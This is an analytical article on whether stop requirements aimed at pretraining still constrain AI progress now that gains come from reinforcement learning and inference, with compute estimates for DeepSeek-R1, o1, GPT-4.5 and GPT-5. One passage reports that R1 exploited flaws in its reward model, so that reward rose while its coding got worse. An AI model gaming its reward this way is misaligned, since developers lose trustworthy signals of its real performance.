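# Whether stopping pretraining still matters when AI capability comes from post-training and inference

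## How a frontier model is built and which parts of it a stop could halt

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, currently the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed pauses, treaties and laws that would require a developer to halt work on such a model if the work became too dangerous. A stop requirement is any such duty, whether it comes from a law, a contract or a company's own policy. Many of the proposals target pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large dataset.

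Pretraining accounts for less of AI progress than it once did. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training after pretraining and from longer computation during use. According to *Trends in AI*, a data page the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the best models have since gained 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Halting pretraining might therefore leave much of AI development running. How much depends on what happens at each stage of building and running a model, and on whether an outsider could detect it.

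### Pretraining

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn text into a guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random, so the first guesses are worthless. The training software feeds in a passage, compares each guess with the token that actually follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently and has learned a great deal but is a poor assistant.

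The cost of all this is easy to estimate. To make a guess, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip). Working backwards from the error to find out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and hence the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills its database of models:

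pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 10^11 (a hundred billion) parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 (fifteen trillion) tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a little under the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and the formula should count only that fraction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the example above. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure more than thirty times too high.

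How long such a run takes depends on how many chips share it. In its estimates of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia H800 chip runs at 15 to 35% of its peak speed during pretraining. At those rates, 10,000 H800s would need 30 to 70 days for 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An Epoch AI researcher told the same publication that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI expects it to level off at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms.

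A run that fills a huge data centre for months is hard to hide, but a run that uses a fixed number of FLOP gets easier to hide every year. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H800. In theory it could finish the example run in five to eleven hours, though in practice the chips would lose much of that time to communicating with one another. Runs at the frontier still stand out because developers keep enlarging them to use the chips they have.

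### Post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to the weights after the base model is finished. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers, using the same arithmetic as in pretraining. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the computation in RL goes into generating the attempts, which uses chips less fully. Epoch AI assumes that it runs at 5 to 20% of peak speed.

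Few developers say how long each stage took. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data, code and intermediate weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the elapsed time for a model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 H100 chips. Post-training took about nine days, much of it spent trying out settings and evaluating the results. After the release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips, which produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. The extra training used about 12% as much chip time as the main pretraining run.

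This model is small by frontier standards, and its proportions may not hold for a large one, especially since developers have greatly expanded RL in the past two years. But it does show that an inspector would have to deal with a stage that can stop, restart weeks later on a modest cluster, and still improve the model.

DeepSeek splits up its post-training even further. For V4, the company first trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each by fine-tuning and then RL. It then merged more than ten of them into one model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. The student model wrote its own attempts, and training moved its probabilities at each token towards those of the specialist for that kind of task. Because this form of post-training is a series of separate runs, all of them could fall below a limit on the size of any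 single run.

The line between pretraining and post-training is also not sharp. Both teams describe a "midtraining" phase near the end of base-model training that uses more carefully chosen data. The Olmo team included instructions and worked reasoning, partly to prepare the model for post-training, and DeepSeek added data from agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. Both teams count this phase as part of pretraining. A law that stopped "pretraining" would need to specify whether it covered midtraining.

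### Inference and scaffolding

Inference is the running of a finished model to produce output. The weights don't change, so there is no backward pass, and the compute needed falls to about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For the example model, an answer of 10,000 tokens, most of them perhaps reasoning that the user never sees, takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP. It would take 4.5 billion such answers to equal the pretraining run, which a service giving 500 million a day would reach in nine days. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, notes that the total inference compute for a widely used system can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude.

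A single request takes seconds, or hours if the model works through a long task, and requests can go to copies of the model in different data centres. Inference as a whole is visible as a large and permanent demand for chips, but no single use of a model stands out the way a pretraining run does. Developers can also let users choose how much inference to use. DeepSeek-V4 has three settings for reasoning effort, and the highest allows the longest reasoning and adds an instruction to be as thorough as possible. DeepSeek trained the model for these settings during RL, but switching between them does not change the weights.

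Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other copies of itself to work with. A 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude much better at programming by connecting it to external tools and databases. Scaffolding involves no training. Engineers can write it in days on ordinary computers, so an inspector counting chips would have no reason to notice it.

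### Why stop requirements settled on pretraining

The best-known early proposal for a halt is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It urged all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed.

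The letter did not specify a stage of training or a FLOP threshold. It did object to a race to "ever-larger" models, and model size is a matter of pretraining. Pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind. The signatories did not want to pause AI development in general. They wanted laboratories to keep making existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable, which is largely post-training work. Taken literally, the letter's central demand would also have covered an RL run that made GPT-4 stronger, but few people in 2023 had reason to worry about the difference between pretraining and post-training.

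A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made a fuller argument for watching pretraining. It held that training compute was the best available metric for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. More compute lowers a model's prediction error along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm, whether through misuse or because it pursues the wrong aims. Compute therefore tracks risk, but only roughly, because all three of these relationships are imprecise.

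The practical advantages of a limit on training compute matter at least as much. Training compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts from the planned size of the model and the dataset. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing anything secret. For a given method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under the limit gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a limit at that level does not affect universities and small firms.

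Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve as a first filter that triggers notification and closer evaluation. They warned against using it alone to determine which safety measures a developer must take. A flat ban on runs above a certain size therefore relies on the threshold more than they recommended.

Heim and Koessler also chose to count only pretraining compute. Their reasons were that scaling laws described pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that downstream developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. This was reasonable in early 2024. But the same paper cites estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If 1% more compute can improve a model that much, its small size is a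 poor reason to leave it out of a rule meant to limit capability. Heim and Koessler proposed allowing for such gains when setting the threshold, and testing models with the improvements included. They added that pretraining might one day matter less, and expected any such change to be gradual.

Heim also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. It found that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened and that training and deployment were converging. It recommended counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to changes in the final model's weights, and noted that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

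Of the original reasons for using the compute metric, the difficulty of circumvention has weakened the most. A developer can keep pretraining under the limit and use more compute for RL without necessarily ending up with a weaker model. The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers warn that a future model could use a fraction of the compute in existing thresholds and still far exceed the capabilities those thresholds were meant to catch. They would still keep the metric because developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the strongest models will probably still come from the developers that use the most compute.

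### Two purposes of a stop

People who want to be able to stop a training run may want either of two quite different things.

The purpose of a stop may be to keep a more capable model from coming into existence. In that case the danger comes from what somebody could do with the finished weights or what the model could do once deployed, not from the run itself, so the best time to act is before the run begins. This is feasible for pretraining, though the time is short. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final run that it will cross a threshold. Stopping a run partway achieves less, because the weights trained so far still exist. The Olmo team planned the training schedule of its 32-billion-parameter model for 5.93 trillion tokens, stopped at 5.5 trillion, and built all its later models of that size on the result. An order that halts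 a pretraining run near its end therefore has to cover the saved weights as well.

People may also want a stop to end a training run that is hazardous while it is in progress. In ordinary pretraining, the model's output affects nothing outside the training software, which compares each predicted token with the real one. In RL with tools, an output can be a command that a computer carries out, such as running a program or fetching a web page. The model issues these commands while its weights are still changing, before anyone has tested that version. Stopping such a run requires someone to watch it who has the authority and technical means to end it immediately. Total FLOP is nearly useless as a warning sign, since a small run with access to the open internet may be more dangerous than an enormous one on a fixed set of text.

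A ban on large pretraining runs suits the first job but does little for the second, unless the hazardous run would have needed a base model that the ban prevented anyone from building. To judge what a ban would achieve in a particular case, one can ask what a rule against new large pretraining runs would have prevented had it already been in force.

How much a ban on pretraining prevents depends heavily on when it starts. If Olmo 3 had been large enough to be covered, a ban before its 47 days of pretraining would have prevented the whole family of models, but a ban on day 48 would have prevented none of them and would still have allowed the three extra weeks of RL.

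DeepSeek-V4 is a harder case, because the company already had an older base model, V3.2, and an earlier version of the same post-training procedure to apply to it. A ban would have left DeepSeek with the older base. In the company's own tests, the bigger V4 base does much better on factual knowledge, scoring 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified against 28.3 for the old one. In programming, it scores 14 points higher on HumanEval but nearly five lower on BigCodeBench. The two are level on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. These scores are for base models, so they don't show how far post-training could have improved the old one.

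## What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 gained after pretraining was finished

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first prominent demonstrations of how much post-training could improve an existing base model. OpenAI disclosed little about o1's training, though the model probably started from GPT-4o, the company's general-purpose model from earlier in 2024. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model and released it in January 2025, a month after V3. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature*, describes R1's training in enough detail to check what it cost.

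### How reasoning training works

DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it made by applying RL directly to V3's base model. It skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples, because the team suspected that imitating human solutions would keep the model from finding better ones. Each training step went like this:

1. The software picked 32 questions, in fields such as mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check.
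2. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all. The prompt told it to reason first and then answer, and did not tell it how to reason.
3. A program scored the attempts. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against test cases. Attempts in the right format earned an extra reward.
4. The software compared each attempt with the other 15 at the same question.
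5. It changed the weights to make the better attempts likelier and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step gives the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each attempt receives an "advantage":

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a bigger effect. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

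For the weight update, the software takes the ratio r between an attempt's probability under the new weights and its probability under the old ones. It then maximises the average, over all attempts, of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

The clipping holds r within a band around 1, which limits the gain from changing the model a lot in one update. D measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for that difference. DeepSeek kept β small, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the whole run.

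During training, R1-Zero went from writing hundreds of tokens per question to thousands, although nothing in the reward favoured long answers. Longer reasoning more often ended in a correct answer, so training reinforced it. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, according to the supplement to Guo and colleagues' paper. At step 8,200 of 10,400, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and scores jumped.

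Guo and colleagues tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. Its score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it gave the most common answer from several attempts. The researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had reported a rise from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps. Their starting score is too low, and their final score leaves out the gains that came with the longer limit.

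### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but it mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning and wrote poorly on general subjects. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and ran RL again with an added reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to help produce a dataset of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning. It then started again from the V3 base model, fine-tuned it on this dataset, and finished with 1,700 steps of RL.

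For most of that last stage, the rewards for reasoning still came from fixed rules. DeepSeek used a reward model only in the last 400 steps, to score answers by predicting what people would prefer. When trained with the reward model for longer, R1 tended to exploit its flaws. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

The later training stages did little for mathematics. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, two points above R1-Zero, and did slightly worse than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It improved far more at following instructions, with its IF-Eval score rising from 46.6 to 83.3. The first RL run had therefore produced most of the mathematical ability, and the later stages made the model usable. DeepSeek started from the same base weights three times in the process.

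### What the reinforcement learning cost

The DeepMind and Epoch AI writers put R1-Zero's RL at one fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model, V3. The figure comes from Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which was published before DeepSeek disclosed its settings. Its author assumed 1,024 questions per step and 64 attempts at each, as in an earlier DeepSeek project. With 8,000 steps and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt, the total is about 2.1 × 10^12 tokens. At 8 FLOP per token for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters, the estimate for RL is roughly 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule of thumb for pretraining is 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so V3's 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

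The author named the number of attempts as the largest uncertainty. The estimate assumed 65,536 per step, but DeepSeek used 512, which is 128 times fewer. Recalculating with 10,400 steps of 512 attempts gives about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute. That is probably somewhat low, since the attempts got longer late in the run.

DeepSeek's chip-time figures provide a second check. R1-Zero's RL ran on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 2.664 million chip-hours, so the RL used 3.8% as much chip time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same share. Adding the later stages of R1 brings the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of pretraining's, which would cost $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

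Chip time overstates how much computation RL used relative to pretraining, because chips run further below their peak speed in RL. At the speeds assumed in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 101,000 chip-hours of RL come to between 1.8 and 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the reported hours are right, the one-fifth estimate must be too high, because even at peak speed throughout, the chips could have done only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit precision Epoch AI assumes.

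| How to count R1-Zero's RL | Amount | Share of V3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's early estimate | 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 19% |
| DeepSeek's reported chip time | 101,000 chip-hours | 3.8% |
| Chip time converted to FLOP | 1.8–7.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.5–2% |
| Disclosed number of attempts, 4,000 tokens each | 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.2% |

An inspector who monitors how long chips are busy should use the 3.8% figure. Under a rule that counts FLOP, the run would have looked even smaller, at 2% or less. Neither figure includes failed runs or DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but the pretraining figure also excludes such research.

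Later developers could reduce even this training by learning from existing reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed under 10^20 FLOP of RL, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek itself used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller Qwen and Llama models, which other companies had pretrained.

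### o1 compared with GPT-4o

The gains from GPT-4o to o1 were about as large as R1-Zero's. These are the scores for a single attempt in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024):

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

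Epoch AI's own tests gave very similar results. In the comparison it published with the DeepMind writers, the score rises from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH. These results date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 answer nearly all the questions on both tests correctly.

The same writers believe that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. This is a guess, because OpenAI has published neither figure and has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o. It is plausible because DeepSeek got similar scores with R1, whose reasoning training took an even smaller share of its pretraining compute.

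Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their scores, and uses it to estimate how much pretraining compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would need about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. The estimate is rough. For a similar pair of Claude models from Anthropic, the plausible range ran from no gain to a hundredfold. But if the ninefold figure is even close, OpenAI used perhaps a tenth more training compute to achieve a gain that would otherwise have required a ninefold increase in pretraining.

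### Whether post-training deserves the credit

Pretraining still matters under this scoring method because the model learns from a question only if some of its attempts succeed and others fail. R1-Zero started with an average of 15.6% on AIME. At that success rate, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a question will be right. If the model succeeded once in a thousand attempts, the chance would be 1.6%, and nearly all the computation spent on that question would be wasted.

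V3's base model could already produce plausible solutions. DeepSeek attributes this to the large amount of mathematics and code in its pretraining data, and notes that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI's analysis of R1, most of the difficulty was in getting a base model as good as V3. Separately, it takes controlled experiments to tell whether RL adds new abilities or draws out ones the base model already has.

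Some of the gain also came from inference. OpenAI tested o1 at its highest setting for computation per question, so its scores combine the effects of training and longer thinking. Epoch AI tried to separate the two using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. This may still overstate the effect of training, because even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

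The tests favoured reasoning models because most of them, like the tasks used in reasoning training, have answers that a program can check. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, and a test of creative writing showed little. People who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o clearly preferred o1-preview for mathematics and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. R1 was little better than V3 at software engineering, because each attempt took so long to check that DeepSeek did not use RL there on a large scale. Guo and colleagues expected to fix that in later versions. They were less sure about tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker.

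Nor can anyone assume that the next tenfold increase in RL will do as much as the first. Khatri and colleagues found that, for a fixed model and fixed training data, the score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In a run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. A larger model reached a higher ceiling, and the team also raised the small model's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by doing part of its arithmetic more precisely. A ban on pretraining would therefore have prevented the first improvement but not the second.

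### What a ban would have prevented

A ban on new pretraining would not have stopped o1 if it began after GPT-4o was finished, assuming o1 started from GPT-4o, or R1 if it began after V3 was finished. In both cases the developer already had the pretrained model it needed.

An earlier ban on pretraining would have done more. If it had covered DeepSeek from the day OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it would have prevented V3 and R1 as released. DeepSeek could still have built a reasoning model, because before finishing V3 it had already trained an early version of R1 on an older base model, V2.5. It used that early version's reasoning to help post-train V3. Under the ban, DeepSeek's reasoning model would have been weaker, but nobody has published how much weaker.

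All of this assumes that the ban would have applied to DeepSeek's runs, but a ban with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed both V3 and R1. V3's pretraining used about a third of that amount, and R1-Zero's RL used less than a hundredth.

Someone who knew about the RL run could have stopped it, since it lasted just over eight days. But it used a quarter as many chips as V3's pretraining, for about a seventh of the time, and its size alone would not have revealed it. The run itself posed little danger, because R1 could not use tools and its attempts went only to the programs that scored them. The risk came from the finished weights, which DeepSeek published. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that others could fine-tune the model in ways that weaken its safeguards. After publication, ordering DeepSeek to stop training could not have recalled the copies.

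## How developers divided compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning from GPT-4.5 to 2026

By early 2025, a developer with more chips could use them to train a larger base model or to do more RL. OpenAI released a flagship model based on each approach within about six months, and the second, which relied on more RL, performed better with less training compute.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP if Epoch AI's usual estimate for GPT-4 is right. The model got a cool reception, including from OpenAI. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who writes about AI scaling, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that OpenAI said GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and announced about a month after launch that it would retire the model. Josh You of Epoch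 AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Pretraining still worked, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's eight Llama 3 text models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. Meta released all eight within eight months, so better methods can explain little of the difference between them. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this trend predicts. But Ord estimates that halving a model's remaining error takes a millionfold increase in compute, so a tenfold increase removes only about 11% of the error.

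GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each whole-numbered GPT before it had used around 100 times the training compute of the previous one, and another such step would have taken more than 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not confirmed the training compute of either model. The comparison covers only the final training run. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

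Epoch AI explains the drop with an example. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. Reasoning training cuts the pretraining needed for a given performance by a factor of roughly ten, so $2 million of post-training on a $20 million base model would do as well overall. The total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. These dollar amounts are illustrative. Epoch AI's actual guess for GPT-4.5 is a little under the roughly $500 million that Grok 4 cost xAI.

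According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. A larger model needs more compute for each RL attempt, and the developer also needs suitable tasks and many trial runs to find settings that work. Meanwhile, OpenAI was losing to Anthropic in programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Lower running costs may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI could also have achieved those by distilling a large model into a small one.

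If that account is right, the move away from pretraining was a temporary response to prices and deadlines. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

### Why RL could not keep growing tenfold every few months

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and announced it four months after o1. From cases like this, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that RL compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, according to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Tenfold every four months is a thousandfold a year. The compute in the largest training runs was growing only four- to fivefold a year. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 fell behind even that pace, using less than three times GPT-4's compute.

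RL could grow so fast because it started from almost nothing. Until reasoning models arrived, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. If RL makes up a share s of all training compute, raising it tenfold while pretraining stays the same multiplies the total by

1 + 9s

If RL starts at 1% of training compute, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total and brings RL's share to about 9%. A second tenfold increase adds 83% and makes RL equal to pretraining, and a third multiplies the total by 5.5. A developer on the 2025 trend would make all three increases within a year and use eleven times its original total, at a time when training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up with overall training compute in 2026 and then grow at about the same rate, fourfold a year. It also expected a shortage of good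 tasks, because RL needs many hard problems and people have to design the rewards.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart in which RL took about as much compute as pretraining. If the chart counted chip time, the RL share in FLOP would be smaller, as it was for R1-Zero. There appears to be no public figure for this split in the flagship models of 2026. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but the breakdown is company-wide and doesn't give the split for a particular model.

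### How much a gain from RL costs

Ord doubts that RL can sustain progress for long. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's score on the AIME mathematics contest against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie roughly on straight lines, but the inference line is about twice as steep. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much RL compute.

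To compare RL with pretraining, Ord adds earlier estimates that 100 times as much training compute is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the exchange rate becomes

100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL

Ord estimates that RL compute has to grow a millionfold to match one GPT generation, which is a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in RL is therefore worth little more than doubling pretraining. He thinks developers had already scaled RL about a millionfold by late 2025, and that this had at most doubled the cost of training because RL began so small. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. He expects progress to depend more on inference instead, which adds a cost every time a model is used.

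The middle step is uncertain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord used a simpler rate, at which ten times as much pretraining has the same effect as ten times as much inference. Matching one GPT generation would then take 10,000 times as much RL, rather than a million times as much. That is still far beyond any developer's budget once RL is half the total.

A more serious weakness is that the slope comes from one model on one contest. On the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues found, the slope also depends on where it is measured. Epoch AI's estimate was much more favourable, with tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. The two estimates cover different parts of the curve, because Epoch AI was describing the first large gains from reasoning training and Ord was asking what comes after them. Developers can also aim RL at a skill that is very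 valuable to them, such as writing software, even if the model improves little at everything else. Even so, the growth rates of 2025 could not last, because the limit on them is arithmetic.

### The base models of 2026

OpenAI has since provided direct evidence that pretraining started improving again. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published the company's pretraining record back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly because he hoped developers would agree on limits based on it. He regards most other methods as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

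The record gives each base model's log-perplexity, also called its loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one looks up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p

Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, scored 0.761, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct token. The test text is code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company kept out of training.

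The evaluation group METR fitted a line with one bend to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 was an exception to this slow improvement. The faster improvement began with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5.

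机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology publication, sets some of these figures beside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
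| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not available |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in the base model's loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. But post-training cannot explain Astra's lower loss, because loss is measured on the base model. Astra's loss is 0.115 below GPT-4.5's, about four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. The unreleased model's loss is another 0.029 lower, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

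The table also allows a rough check of Ord's rate. o3 used ten times as much RL as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. At Ord's rate, the added RL should have produced only about a third of the gain from the added pretraining, but it produced about two thirds. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o is not GPT-4 and OpenAI changed more between o1 and o3 than the amount of RL. Still, it suggests that Ord's rate may understate the gains from RL in that period.

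Ord suspects that the bend in OpenAI's record is a measurement artefact. Models tokenize text differently, which affects the average, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. Recent models have probably also trained on more code, which would help them on this test. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. The known change of tokenizer came with GPT-4o, too early to explain a bend in 2026. As for code, Vladimir Ivanov's study of open-weight models found that results on code, web text and mixed data correlated strongly. Training on more code would also be a change in pretraining, though it would make the general improvement look larger than it was.

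Anthropic answered with its own record on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on the RL stage. These are some of the figures for Claude models, which are not on the same scale of loss as OpenAI's:

| Anthropic model | Loss of base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
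| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
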